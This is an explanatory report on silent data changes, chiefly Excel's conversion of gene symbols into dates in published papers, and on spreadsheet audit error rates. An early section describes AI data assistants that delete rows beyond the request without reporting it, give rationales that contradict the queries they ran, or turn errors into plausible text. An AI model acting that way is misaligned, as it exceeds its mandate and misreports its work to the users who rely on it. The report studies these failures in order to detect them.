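# Silent data changes by spreadsheets and AI assistants, and the checks that catch them

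## What silent data changes are and how detection is measured

Programs that store, clean or analyse data sometimes change it without telling the person who supplied it. For example, when a user opens a mailing list containing the Boston postcode 02134 in Microsoft Excel and saves it, the postcode becomes 2134 without any warning. Excel treats the five digits as a number and drops the leading zero because it doesn't affect the number's value.

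Excel removes leading zeros by design. Microsoft's *Keeping leading zeros and large numbers* explains that it does so because formulas and arithmetic need numbers, and lists postal codes, phone numbers and product codes among the data affected. This is an example of type inference, in which a program guesses whether a string is a number, a date, a missing value or plain text. Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* lists other conversions that Excel makes by default. Excel keeps only the first 15 digits of a long number, so 12345678901234567890 becomes 12345678901234500000. It also reads 123E5 as scientific notation and JAN1 as a date, the same kind of guess that turned gene names into dates in published papers.

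A user who knows that every postcode on the list has five digits can easily put the zero back, but nobody can recover the last digits of the long number from the converted file. Users can switch the conversions off, and Excel has an optional warning for when it loads a .csv file (a plain text table with commas between the values). Whether the change is silent therefore depends partly on the settings.

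A *silent transformation* is a change that software makes to data, or to their meaning, without telling the user. *Data corruption* is a change after which the data no longer match the information in the source or what the user intended. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. If Excel turns 007 into 7 in a column of quantities, the change is silent but harmless. If a program announces that it has cut every comment at 255 characters, it has corrupted the comments openly.

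A change of meaning can occur even when every cell in the source file is intact, because the result may be for a different question from the one asked. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a compliance report that counts all transactions when the question concerned only those in a regulated jurisdiction, and a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date.

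### Requested and unrequested changes

Cleaning data means changing them, so the mere presence of a change proves nothing. A cleaner has to correct the errors and also leave the other values alone, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, point out. To judge a change, the user needs to know whether the request covered it, whether it is right, and whether the assistant mentioned it. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to put the dates in a customer file into the form year-month-day:

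| Case | What the assistant does | What the user knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, done well | Turns "3 April 2026" into 2026-04-03 | The dates have a new form |
| Requested, done wrongly | Turns 03/04/2026 into 2026-03-04, though the source meant 3 April | The dates have a new form, but not that some are wrong |
| Unrequested, reported | Also deletes 12 rows that look like duplicates, and lists them | Which rows went, and how to restore them |
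| Unrequested, unreported | Deletes the same 12 rows and mentions only the dates | Nothing about the rows |

The wrong date is also partly silent. The user knows that the assistant converted the column, but not that it treated the first number as the month. That still gives the user a reason to look at the dates. The missing rows are harder to notice because neither the request nor the reply gives any sign of them, and a user who checks only what they asked for will check the wrong column.

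It is often unclear which actions a request covers. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) presents a grading scheme for coding assistants that also applies well to data. The scheme is based on the "effective mandate", meaning the actions a reasonable user would think they had authorised. This depends on the literal request, any stated limits ("only touch this file"), any permissive wording ("clean it up while you're in there") and any approval the user gave earlier in the session. The grader considers whether the task strictly required the action, whether a reasonable user who read the full list of changes would be surprised or annoyed, and whether the action crossed an explicit limit or only an implied one.

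Disclosure counts separately in this scheme. An assistant that asks before it widens the task deviates less than one that acts and then reports, and acting without reporting is worse still. Silent assumptions also count if they resolve an ambiguity in a way that materially shapes the result. The quality of the outcome does not affect the score, so a correct unauthorised change and a botched one score the same if they overstep by the same amount and have the same kind of impact. This fits data work because even if all 12 deleted rows were true duplicates, the user still has a file whose row count changed for a reason they do not know.

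Developers have written similar rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an assistant to stay within a scope that it and the user both understand, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would help, the assistant should tell the user and ask for approval. OpenAI also acknowledges that confirming every step would be impractical, and that too many trivial questions could train users to approve everything. The assistant will therefore always make some decisions itself, and it matters in practice whether it states them. The document sets a standard but gives no evidence of how often models meet it.

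### What the software does

A spreadsheet holds values and formulas in a grid of cells and recalculates the formulas when a value changes. It converts entries by fixed rules, so the same entry under the same settings always gives the same result.

Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model takes in text and produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation given the patterns it learned in training. Two runs on the same file can differ. The model also holds facts from its training, which a spreadsheet's conversion rules do not. Yang and colleagues give the example of a table that lists someone other than the real director for a well-known film. A model may change the entry to match what it learned in training. Even if the new entry is factually correct, the edit is an error, because the task was to keep the table's entries.

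In this report, an AI assistant is a system built on a language model that edits or analyses data on request. It is an agent when it takes many steps on its own. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act in a loop, where it takes in information, decides what to do, and acts on the result. The software around the model is the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, the guardrails, and the management of what the model reads as parts of the harness. The model only produces text that requests an action, and the harness carries out the action.

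When a model works on a data file, the harness typically shows it the column names and some rows. The model writes a short program, and the harness runs it on the file and returns the output. The model then writes another program or replies to the user. The file can therefore change in a step the user never sees. Type inference can also change values at this stage. For example, pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, by default reads a column of postcodes such as 02134 as whole numbers.

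Some systems have the model edit the values directly instead of writing a program. A program applies one rule to every row, and someone can check it by reading the rule and running it again. With direct edits, any cell may change independently of the others, and the only way to find the changes is to compare the result with the original.

The assistant's closing message is separate from the file. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of what an agent said and did from the outcome, which is the final state of the data. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, if an assistant says "I only reformatted the dates", the user can check that claim against the file.

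### Why a silent error is harder to notice than a crash

When a program crashes, it stops and usually prints a message, so the user knows there is no result to rely on. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) distinguishes visible from silent failures in agents that fetch data from other services. Most failures are visible because the service returns an error, takes too long, or sends malformed data. In a silent failure, the response looks successful but does not answer the request. *RITE* (2026), a test of e-commerce agents, applies much the same criterion: the output fits the expected format and raises no error, but is wrong.

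A silent error is a wrong result that looks like a normal one. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user wanted two top-five rankings side by side, which should give five rows. The agent joined the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database paired every row of one with every row of the other, and the agent delivered a table of 25 rows. The join did exactly what the code specified. A user who expected five rows would catch this at a glance, but the row count would be much less of a clue if the lists were long and of unequal length.

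Helpful changes make detection harder because they remove the signs that people look for. Someone who sees a blank cell in a column of incomes may ask why it is blank. If an assistant fills it with the column's average, the column looks complete and no longer shows that someone declined to answer. The assistant's explanation can also mislead. In one example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, the analysis left out trial accounts according to the written rationale, but the query behind it included them. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, uses the term "fail-plausible" for a related behaviour, in which a language model receives an error from an earlier step and turns it into fluent, believable text. Reading the answer carefully does not help much against this, because the error arose before the text was written.

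### Error rates, detection rates and their units

The error rate is the share of items that are wrong before anyone checks. The detection rate is the share of those errors that a given check finds. The escape rate is the share of errors still present after all checks. Suppose 1% of 20,000 cells are wrong and a check finds 60% of those 200 errors. If the user corrects all 120 errors found, 80 remain and the escape rate is 40%. Further checks lower the escape rate, but if they tend to miss the same errors, they lower it by less than multiplying the checks' miss rates would suggest.

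Calculating a detection rate requires a count of all the errors, including those that nobody found. Testers therefore plant a known number of errors, called seeded errors. If they plant 50 and the check finds 30, the detection rate is 60% for errors of that kind. The rate may be quite different for kinds of errors they didn't plant.

Checks also flag correct items, and these false alarms can outnumber the real finds when errors are rare. If 30 rows in a list of 20,000 are wrong, a check that finds 90% of them but also flags 1% of the correct rows will flag 27 wrong rows and about 200 correct ones. Only about one flag in eight then marks an actual error. Someone has to go through every flag, and may well stop reading carefully before the end.

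All of these figures depend on the unit. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) sets two measures side by side: the cell error rate, the percentage of cells with an error, and the spreadsheet error rate, the percentage of spreadsheets with at least one. A low value of one goes together with a high value of the other. If each cell is wrong with probability p, it is right with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, all n cells are right with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

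chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each cell has a 1% chance of containing an error, a sheet of 100 cells has about a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^100).

| Error rate per cell | 10 cells | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

People tend to underestimate this. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, writes that many people, told that 5% of formulas are wrong, put the chance of an error anywhere in the spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. Ten formulas are enough to bring it to 40%. (His running text gives the power term itself as the chance of an error. It is the chance of no error, and his table has the right figures.)

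It also matters whether n counts formula cells or unique formulas. A user who copies one formula down a column can create thousands of formula cells but only one unique formula. In *Correctness is not enough*, Pryor (2008) asks which of these a published error rate refers to. One of her spreadsheets had 10,587 formula cells and 37 unique formulas. At a 1% error rate per unique formula, the chance of at least one error is 31%. At 1% per formula cell, an error is practically certain. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports a rule that solves part of this problem by counting an error once, in the cell where it occurred, even if copies repeat it or other cells use the wrong result.

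For a user who needs one number from a file, the relevant n is the number of cells that feed into it. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) considers chains of cells that lead to a bottom line. If each of the 25 cells in a chain has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 22% chance that the bottom line depends on at least one wrong cell. Error rates for scientific papers can use the whole paper as the unit, so that a paper with ten data tables counts as faulty if a single entry is wrong. The same set of papers could have an error rate of 20% per paper and 0.1% per entry.

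The formula assumes that errors are independent, which fits silent data changes rather badly. Type inference often converts a whole column at once, so some files have hundreds of errors and most have none. In a large collection of 100-cell sheets with a cell error rate of 1%, about 63% of sheets would contain an error if errors were independent. If the same number of errors completely filled one sheet in every hundred, only 1% of sheets would contain an error.

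### A random spot check and a rule

Suppose that software has altered 30 names in a list of 20,000 rows, and a user compares 100 random rows with the original. Each row has a 0.15% chance of being altered, so the chance that the sample includes at least one altered row is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^100, or about 14%. About six times out of seven, the sample is clean. The user then learns very little, because at the usual 95% confidence level a clean sample of 100 rows is compatible with up to nearly 600 altered rows in the list.

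The 14% is the chance of an alarm. The detection rate is only 0.5%, because the user reads 0.5% of the rows and so finds, on average, the same share of the alterations. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one altered row, the user would have to compare about 1,900 rows, and would then typically find about three of the 30. People also miss some alterations in the rows they read. If the user spots an altered name only 60% of the time, the chance of an alarm falls from 14% to about 9%.

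A rule that searches every row for the altered form avoids the sampling problem. If the alteration turned names into dates, a search for entries shaped like dates finds all 30. For postcodes, the rule could flag any entry with fewer than five digits. Its detection rate is close to 100% for the form it describes and zero for everything else, so it would miss a postcode that an assistant had replaced with another valid one. Someone must also know the form in advance. A spot check doesn't require knowing the form, which is the main reason to keep it. It suits common errors of unknown form but is nearly useless against rare ones.

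## How often spreadsheets corrupted published gene lists

Geneticists have searched thousands of published files for date-shaped entries, using the kind of search just described. This produced some of the largest measurements of a silent transformation in finished work. Biologists refer to genes by short official symbols, such as SEPT2 for septin 2, and Excel converts some of these symbols to dates. Genomics papers often come with supplementary Excel files that list thousands of symbols in one column, and other researchers download and reuse these files.

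### How SEPT2 becomes a five-digit number

When a user opens a text file containing SEPT2 in Excel with the default settings, Excel converts the entry to the date 2 September and displays 2-Sep. Typing or pasting the symbol has the same effect. Excel stores the date as a serial number that counts the days from 1 January 1900. The entry has no year, so Excel adds the current one, and in 2016 SEPT2 became 42615, the serial number of 2 September 2016.

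Normally the user sees only the date, not the number the spreadsheet stores for it. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gene name errors* that the number appears when someone changes the column's format to "number" or "text" and then saves the file. A user who notices 2-Sep and chooses "text" to get the gene name back gets 42615 instead.

| Step | What the user sees | What Excel stores |
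|---|---|---|
| The text file before Excel opens it | SEPT2 | Nothing yet |
| The user opens the file in 2016 | 2-Sep | 42615, formatted as a date |
| The user sets the column to "text" or "number" | 42615 | 42615, no longer formatted as a date |
| The user saves the file | 42615 | 42615, with no trace of the date or the gene |

*Mistaken Identifiers* (Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues, 2004), the first report of the problem, called the conversion irreversible. No Excel setting turns 42615 back into SEPT2, but someone who knows that the column held human genes can usually work out the name. *Gene Updater* (Koh, Ooi and colleagues, 2022) lists the 28 human gene symbols that Excel most often converts, and 24 of them each become a date that no other symbol on the list does. Of the other four, MARC1 and MARCH1 both become 1 March, and MARC2 and MARCH2 both become 2 March. The genes in each pair are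 quite different, as the MARC genes have a role in making nitric oxide and the MARCH genes in attaching a small tag called ubiquitin to other proteins.

To tell them apart, a reader needs another column, such as a gene description or an accession number (the gene's identifier in a public database). Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, found 987 damaged files, 166 of which had no such column.

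Some files seem to have gone through more than one conversion. Abeysooriya and colleagues found one paper that listed septin genes as Aug-97, Aug-98 and so on up to Aug-11, with MARCH genes in February and a DEC gene in November. They give no cause, but the pattern fits a mix-up between Excel's two calendars, which start in 1900 and 1904. The same serial number represents dates four years and a day apart in the two calendars, so a mix-up can turn 1 September 2001 into 31 August 1997. A repair that looked only for dates in March, September and December would miss all of these genes.

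Excel also converts some identifiers into floating-point numbers. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, labelled its mouse DNA clones with codes such as 2310009E13. Excel reads the E as "times ten to the power of", so it converts the code to 2.310009 × 10^19 and displays 2.31E+19. (Zeeberg and colleagues and Ziemann and colleagues both print 2.31E+13, an arithmetic error.) The cell keeps the remaining digits while the file stays in Excel format. If the user saves it as a .csv file, Excel writes only what the cell shows, so 2310009E13 and 2312345E13 both become 2.31E+19 and the entry no longer identifies the clone.

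More than 2,000 of RIKEN's 60,770 identifiers, about 3%, had this form. The E comes from the plates in which laboratories store clones, which have lettered rows and numbered columns. A standard plate has 8 rows of 12 wells, so row E holds 12 of its 96 clones. Zeeberg and colleagues point out that a laboratory that labels clones only by plate, row and column could therefore lose 12.5% of its identifiers.

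### What the three studies measured

Zeeberg and colleagues found the problem while testing two programs for analysing gene data, when some gene names kept coming back as "unknown". They traced these to Excel and listed 30 gene names that it turned into dates. One was DEC1 ("deleted in esophageal cancer 1"), which they describe as a tumour suppressor. They also found a converted name in LocusLink, a carefully maintained public gene database, which had copied it from a map of matching human and mouse genes. They did not estimate how many files contained errors, but they included a short script that searched for dates and floating-point numbers, and the later scans used a similar search.

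Ziemann and colleagues scanned the supplementary files of 18 journals. Abeysooriya, Ziemann and colleagues then screened 166,139 articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They chose articles with a word beginning with "genom" in the title or abstract, about 5% of the archive for the years studied.

| | Ziemann and colleagues | Abeysooriya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication years | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 |
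| Papers with Excel gene lists | 3,597 | 11,117 |
| Papers with at least one confirmed conversion | 704 (19.6%) | 3,436 (30.9%) |
| Damaged files | 987 | 5,086 |
| Forms searched for | Dates and floating-point numbers | The same, plus five-digit numbers |

The scanners worked in much the same way. A script downloaded the Excel files and converted them into plain tables. It then compared each column with the official gene symbols of ten species and treated the column as a gene list if at least five entries matched. (In the 2016 version, the five had to be in the first 20 rows.) Next it searched the whole column for dates and numbers in place of gene symbols, such as 2-Sep, 2006/09/02 or 9.33E+22.

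People then opened every flagged file. The quickest way to confirm the damage is to sort the column, because Excel puts numbers, including dates, above text. The later study flagged 5,136 files, and checking them took four people a few weeks, according to Ziemann's blog post *Gene name errors: Redux* (2021). Fifty of the files, about 1%, were false alarms.

Neither team reports opening a sample of the files that the script had not flagged, so they measured false alarms but not how many errors the scripts missed. The scripts certainly missed some errors, because they skipped gene lists that ran across a row instead of down a column, and the 2016 script did not look for five-digit numbers. While checking files by hand, Abeysooriya and colleagues also noticed two papers in which the gene P2RY1 appeared as "7", which neither script could have recognised. Both percentages are therefore probably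 too low for the papers they cover.

Ziemann and colleagues also scanned the Gene Expression Omnibus, an archive where researchers deposit data on gene activity. They found errors in 228 (39.7%) of the 574 Excel files with gene lists. That rate is per file, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19.6% rate for papers.

### Rates by year and by journal

The share of papers with errors did not fall after 2016, although Abeysooriya and colleagues had expected it to because the first scan had attracted a lot of attention. It was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020, and ranged from 28.1% to 32.9% in the intervening years. The number of affected papers rose from 282 to 698 a year because many more papers came with gene lists. Ziemann and Abeysooriya wrote in The Conversation in 2021 that the problem was "actually getting worse", but this is true only of the number of affected papers.

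The jump from 19.6% to 30.9% between the two scans is harder to explain. Abeysooriya and colleagues give two reasons, the five-digit numbers and the wider range of journals. To test the first, they sorted 2,160 damaged files by type of error:

| Type of error | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dates such as Mar-1 or 1-Mar | 1,797 | 83.2% |
| Five-digit numbers | 340 | 15.7% |
| Dates in the form day/month/year | 19 | 0.9% |
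| Floating-point numbers | 4 | 0.2% |

They conclude that five-digit numbers are common enough to account for the difference. The arithmetic does not quite support this. Taking 15.7% off the 30.9% leaves about 26%, still well above 19.6%. The wider range of journals does not close the gap either. Ten journals appear in the published tables of both studies, and the later rate is higher in all ten. Five of them show the pattern:

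| Journal | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| *BMC Bioinformatics* | 13.8% | 24.7% |
| *PLOS ONE* | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| *BMC Genomics* | 19.7% | 25.2% |
| *Nucleic Acids Research* | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| *Nature* | 31.1% | 44.1% |

Part of the rise may come from the different years the scans covered. The first scan goes back to 2005, when papers may have had fewer or shorter gene lists. Running the newer script on the older files would show how much of the difference comes from the script, but neither study reports doing this. Without that test, the two figures are not good evidence that authors became more careless. The flat yearly rates from 2014 to 2020 are better evidence of the trend because a single script produced them all.

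Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, tended to have higher error rates. The Spearman correlation was 0.59 among the 37 journals with at least 50 papers containing Excel gene lists. *Cell* had errors in 39 of 74 such papers (52.7%), while *Frontiers in Plant Science* had them in 6.7%. Abeysooriya and colleagues suggest that papers in prestigious journals come with more and longer gene lists, which give Excel more chances to convert a name, but they did not test this.

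The rate also varied by species. It was 38.6% for papers with mouse gene lists, 30.5% for human ones and 14.9% for thale cress, a plant common in laboratories. This probably contributes to the low rates in plant journals, so a correlation across journals is weak evidence of how carefully each journal checks its files.

### What the 30.9% counts

Among papers with Excel gene lists, 30.9% had at least one damaged gene name. Such figures are easy to misquote. *The importance of being the HGNC* (2022), an article about the committee that names human genes, gives the earlier figure as roughly twenty percent of "datasets in the literature", but that calculation left out papers without Excel gene lists. The affected papers are about 2% of all 166,139 genomics articles that Abeysooriya and colleagues screened. The error rate by file is 21.5%, or 5,086 of the 23,670 Excel files with gene lists.

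The share of damaged names is far smaller. Ziemann and colleagues counted 23,861 converted names in their 987 damaged files, an average of 24 per file. In a list of 20,000 genes, that is about 0.12% of the names, so a spot check of 100 random rows would usually miss them all. This helps explain why authors, reviewers and editors missed the errors, although several files had a date in the first few lines, where a quick look would have found it.

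Neither scan checked whether any paper's conclusions were wrong. A damaged supplementary file does not show that the analysis used damaged names, since the authors may have done their calculations in other software and used Excel only to prepare the results for publication.

### Do the errors matter?

The main argument that these errors matter little is that they affect few genes. About 30 of roughly 44,000 human gene names are affected, less than 0.1%, and most genomic studies look for patterns across many genes, which losing 30 will rarely change. Abeysooriya and colleagues cite a 2016 piece in *Nature Genetics* for the view that the errors have little effect on a paper's conclusions. Ziemann told a reporter for Quartz's *Years of genomics research is riddled with errors* that the conversion affects only about two dozen genes, though he called it "still annoying."

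Ziemann and Abeysooriya largely accept this point about conclusions, but their reply is about checking. If a date in a column of gene names can pass through peer review, they ask, what other errors might be among the thousands of data points? One of their examples is a biomedical study in which someone shifted a whole set of sample labels by one position. This completely changed the results, which had served to justify the choice of drugs in a clinical trial. The error was as silent as Excel's date conversions and much harder to see, though Excel's type inference did not cause it.

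A date among gene names shows that nobody checked the column carefully, which is a good reason to distrust the file. It does not show how many other errors the file contains, or whether the numbers in the next column are right.

Excel converts the same gene names every time, so the damage falls repeatedly on a few gene families, which the count of 30 genes does not show. Koh and colleagues found that many of the vulnerable genes belong to the same processes, including cell division, in which the septins have a role. Thirteen of the 28 vulnerable symbols in their list begin with SEPT. Researchers often feed a gene list into a program that looks up each symbol in a database of such processes. The program does not recognise 2-Sep, so the gene drops out of the analysis. Combining ten damaged files to study septins may not help, because the same genes may be missing from all ten.

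Silent conversions make up a small part of publicly reported spreadsheet failures. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) sorted 121 such cases from 1995 to 2026 by cause. Six came from the software's size limits or automatic conversions, while 71 came from errors in formulas, data entry and data handling. However, the collection consists mostly of severe cases, and it can't include conversions that nobody noticed.

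Whether the errors matter therefore depends on how the reader uses the file. They will hardly change a genome-wide summary, but a search for a particular septin gene may find nothing.

### Warnings and repair tools

Warnings to authors had no visible effect. In 2004, Zeeberg and colleagues explained in *BMC Bioinformatics* how to avoid the conversion, for instance by marking the gene column as text when importing a file. In 2014–2020, 24.7% of the journal's papers with Excel gene lists still had errors. The precautions work, but users have to know about the problem and remember the precautions each time they open a file or paste data. According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, many users with lists of tens of thousands of genes did not know the conversion was happening. Microsoft said in 2016 that the default settings suit most everyday uses and that customers can change how Excel represents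 their data, according to Petri's *MS Excel's Science SNAFUs*.

Several tools repair converted names. *Truke* (Mallona and Peinado, 2017) describes a web page that marks converted names and restores those it can. *HGNChelper* describes an R package that corrects converted and outdated human and mouse gene symbols. Gene Updater, by Koh and colleagues, automatically restores a name when only one gene matches the date, and has the user choose the gene for 1 March and 2 March.

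Koh and colleagues tested Gene Updater on files from June 2022. It could repair 22 of the 28 files with date errors. The other six contained 1 March or 2 March and had no column describing the genes. The repair works well for known errors in human gene lists, but it helps only if someone runs it. Abeysooriya and colleagues saw no sign that the tools available by 2021 had lowered the error rate in published papers.

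### Switching to another program

Whether another spreadsheet program is safer than Excel depends on the version. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone, while LibreOffice converted them just as Excel did. When Abeysooriya and colleagues repeated the test in 2021, the results for Google Sheets and LibreOffice had reversed. Excel and Google Sheets converted a short list of names whether it was opened, pasted or typed, while LibreOffice and Gnumeric, another free program, left it unchanged each time. A laboratory that had moved to Google Sheets on the earlier advice would have been exposed to the problem again without any announcement. Anyone relying on a program to leave names alone needs to test the installed version on a few known symbols, such as SEPT7 and MARCH3.

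Abeysooriya and colleagues would prefer researchers to use scripts in Python or R, which leave a record of each step and do not turn gene names into dates. They do not expect a ban on Excel attachments to solve much by itself, because authors could export the damaged sheet as a text file.

### Renaming the genes

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which assigns the official symbols of human genes, eventually changed the names instead. Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues (2020), in *Genenames.org*, write that advising users to change their Excel settings clearly could not solve the problem. After consulting researchers who worked on the genes, the committee renamed 27 of them:

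| Old symbols | New symbols | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| SEPT1, SEPT2 and so on | SEPTIN1, SEPTIN2 and so on | 13 |
| MARCH1, MARCH2 and so on | MARCHF1, MARCHF2 and so on | 11 |
| MARC1 and MARC2 | MTARC1 and MTARC2 | 2 |
| DEC1 | DELEC1 | 1 |

Unlike a warning, renaming a gene protects people who have never heard of the problem. But Tweedie and colleagues note that changing a symbol causes confusion and could even lead to a wrong diagnosis if the gene is linked to a disease. The committee therefore changes symbols only when the benefit clearly outweighs these risks.

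The new names don't change files that already exist. Koh and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most published data on gene activity still used the old names. Gene names in other species are also vulnerable. When Abeysooriya and colleagues put all the gene names of animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms in the Ensembl database through Excel, it turned 1,544 names from 104 species and strains into dates.

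A spreadsheet's language settings can cause further errors. The human gene AGO2 became Aug-02 in a few files, perhaps because August is *agosto* in Italian and Spanish, and TAMM41 became Jan-41, apparently because January is *tammikuu* in Finnish. In another file, the protein name jun-1 became May-31. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspect that the spreadsheet read it as "June minus 1".

### Microsoft's setting

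Excel users could not switch off the date conversion when Abeysooriya and colleagues published their scan in 2021. Microsoft added a setting for this in 2022. In October 2023, Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* announced an improved setting for everyone with a recent enough version of Excel. The setting lets users keep an entry such as SEPT2 as text when they type it, paste it or open it from a text file.

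The conversions remain on by default, so users still have to find the setting to turn them off. According to Microsoft's *Data import and analysis options in Excel*, the warning for .csv files is also on by default. It gives some protection to people who have never opened the settings, but it does not cover typing or pasting. Under Fifadra's announcement, several users complained that the warning never appeared, or that Excel kept converting their files with every option switched off. These are individual complaints, but they justify testing the setting on a small file before relying on it.

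Even when the setting works as described, it doesn't prevent every conversion. Microsoft warns that entries with a space or another character, such as JAN-1, may still become dates, so a name like jun-1 could still be converted. The setting also has no effect while a macro (a small program inside Excel) is running. Harkins explains in *How to Control Data Conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that the setting applies to the installed program, not to the file. A researcher who has switched the conversions off can therefore send a correct .csv file to a colleague whose copy of Excel converts the names on opening.

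### The years after 2020

No full scan covers 2021 to 2026, so it is unknown whether the new gene names or the Excel setting have lowered the error rate.

The few figures from 2022 show no improvement. In a June 2022 test, Koh and colleagues found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols, or 34.6%. The sample was small, and about half of the files came from one journal, *Nature Communications*. Koh and colleagues also cite monthly reports from Ziemann's automatic scan, which found roughly 50 to 100 papers with errors each month. For comparison, the 698 papers that Abeysooriya and colleagues confirmed for 2020 average about 58 a month. The 2022 figures predate the general release of the Excel setting and came only about two years after the renaming, when many papers would still have relied on older data.

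Old errors also persist in files that people reuse. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genetic material for biological risks, used a table of cancer genes with 27,960 rows. Eighteen of its gene symbols were still dates, such as 1-MAR. The researchers deleted those entries and did not try to restore the names. They needed a precise search, because a loose one for damaged DEC names would also have removed DECR1, a real gene whose name was intact.

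## What spreadsheet audits show about finding errors

The gene-name scans worked because the researchers knew what a converted name looks like. Most spreadsheet errors have no recognizable form to search for. A formula that adds up the wrong column returns an ordinary-looking number, so someone has to understand the sheet to see that it is wrong. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often spreadsheets contain such errors and how many of them people and programs find.

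The evidence comes from field audits and laboratory studies. Field auditors look for genuine errors in a spreadsheet that an organisation uses. Nobody knows how many errors it contains, so the auditors can count what they find but cannot calculate a detection rate. In a laboratory study, people either build a sheet from a written problem or inspect a sheet that contains known errors. The researchers know the right answers, so they can calculate detection rates, though mostly for students working on small sheets.

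### Field audits from 1987 to 2000

The information systems researcher Raymond Panko has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. His *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) lists field audits of 367 spreadsheets. The larger audits were by the researchers Davies and Ikin, by Butler at the British tax authority, and by the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG.

| Auditor and year | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted |
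|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | 21% | "Serious" errors |
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors that led to a demand for more tax |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | Errors that led to a demand for more tax |

Overall, the auditors found errors in 24% of the spreadsheets, but in 91% of the 54 examined in 1997 or later. This doesn't mean that spreadsheets got worse. Butler's 273 tax spreadsheets make up three quarters of the collection, and their error count left out errors that made a business pay too much tax. Panko also thinks most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors.

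Only a few auditors reported a cell error rate. Hicks and his colleagues found a rate of 1.2% in a large budgeting model at the telephone company NYNEX, Lukasik found 2.2% and 2.5% in two sheets, and Butler found 0.4% in seven later sheets.

Disastrous errors may be rare. Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, interviewed the heads of two British auditing practices. Each estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets had truly severe errors, which one of them called "show stoppers".

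### The Dartmouth audits

The best-documented field audits come from Dartmouth College. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) had students and recent graduates audit 50 working spreadsheets from companies, public bodies and the web. The median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas. The auditors had about ten hours of training and could not talk to the people who had built the spreadsheets.

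The auditors began by running two auditing programs. One, Spreadsheet Professional, draws a map of each sheet that marks every cell as a label, a number, an original formula or a copy of another formula. If a column contains 50 copies of one formula and a typed number in the middle, the number stands out. The program also runs 25 tests, including one for formulas that refer to blank cells. The auditors checked whatever the programs flagged, then read all the remaining formulas.

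An audit of 50 spreadsheets found errors in 47 of them. The 483 separate mistakes affected 4,855 of the 270,722 formula cells, or 1.79%. The errors were very unevenly spread, with 1,711 of the affected cells in a single spreadsheet.

| Type of error | Mistakes | Cells affected |
|---|---|---|
| Number typed into a formula ("hard-coding") | 182 | 2,111 |
| Reference to the wrong cell | 159 | 1,074 |
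| Wrong logic | 106 | 1,389 |
| Faulty copying and pasting | 17 | 206 |
| Something left out | 13 | 65 |
| Wrong input data | 6 | 10 |

Hard-coding is the most debatable type of error counted, because a formula with a 25% tax rate typed into it gives the right result until the rate changes. If hard-coding is excluded from the count, the cell error rate drops to about 1.0%.

*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) explains that most spreadsheets do not document where their data came from, so auditors have no practical way to check the data. The ten cells with wrong input data are therefore no evidence that input data are nearly always right. An audit would also usually miss a value that software had altered before the sheet's author pasted it in.

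That second study measured how much errors matter. Staff at five organisations volunteered 25 spreadsheets, and two researchers independently audited each one. They then went through every suspicious cell with the person who had built the spreadsheet. Of the 381 issues they raised, 117 turned out to be errors, spread across 16 of the 25 spreadsheets.

Forty-seven of the 117 errors had no effect on any result, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. The other 70 errors did change a result. Of the 66 changes that the researchers could express as percentages, 47 were below 10% and four were above 100%. The largest error changed a spreadsheet figure by about $110 million, but the researchers did not trace whether anyone lost money because of it.

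Two sheets from one organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while the five sheets from a small consulting company had none. The researchers had the impression that the care taken over a sheet did not depend on what was at stake. One nearly perfect sheet was used to draw up staff rotas for a medical practice, where a mistake would have done little harm. Some of the most error-prone sheets calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions.

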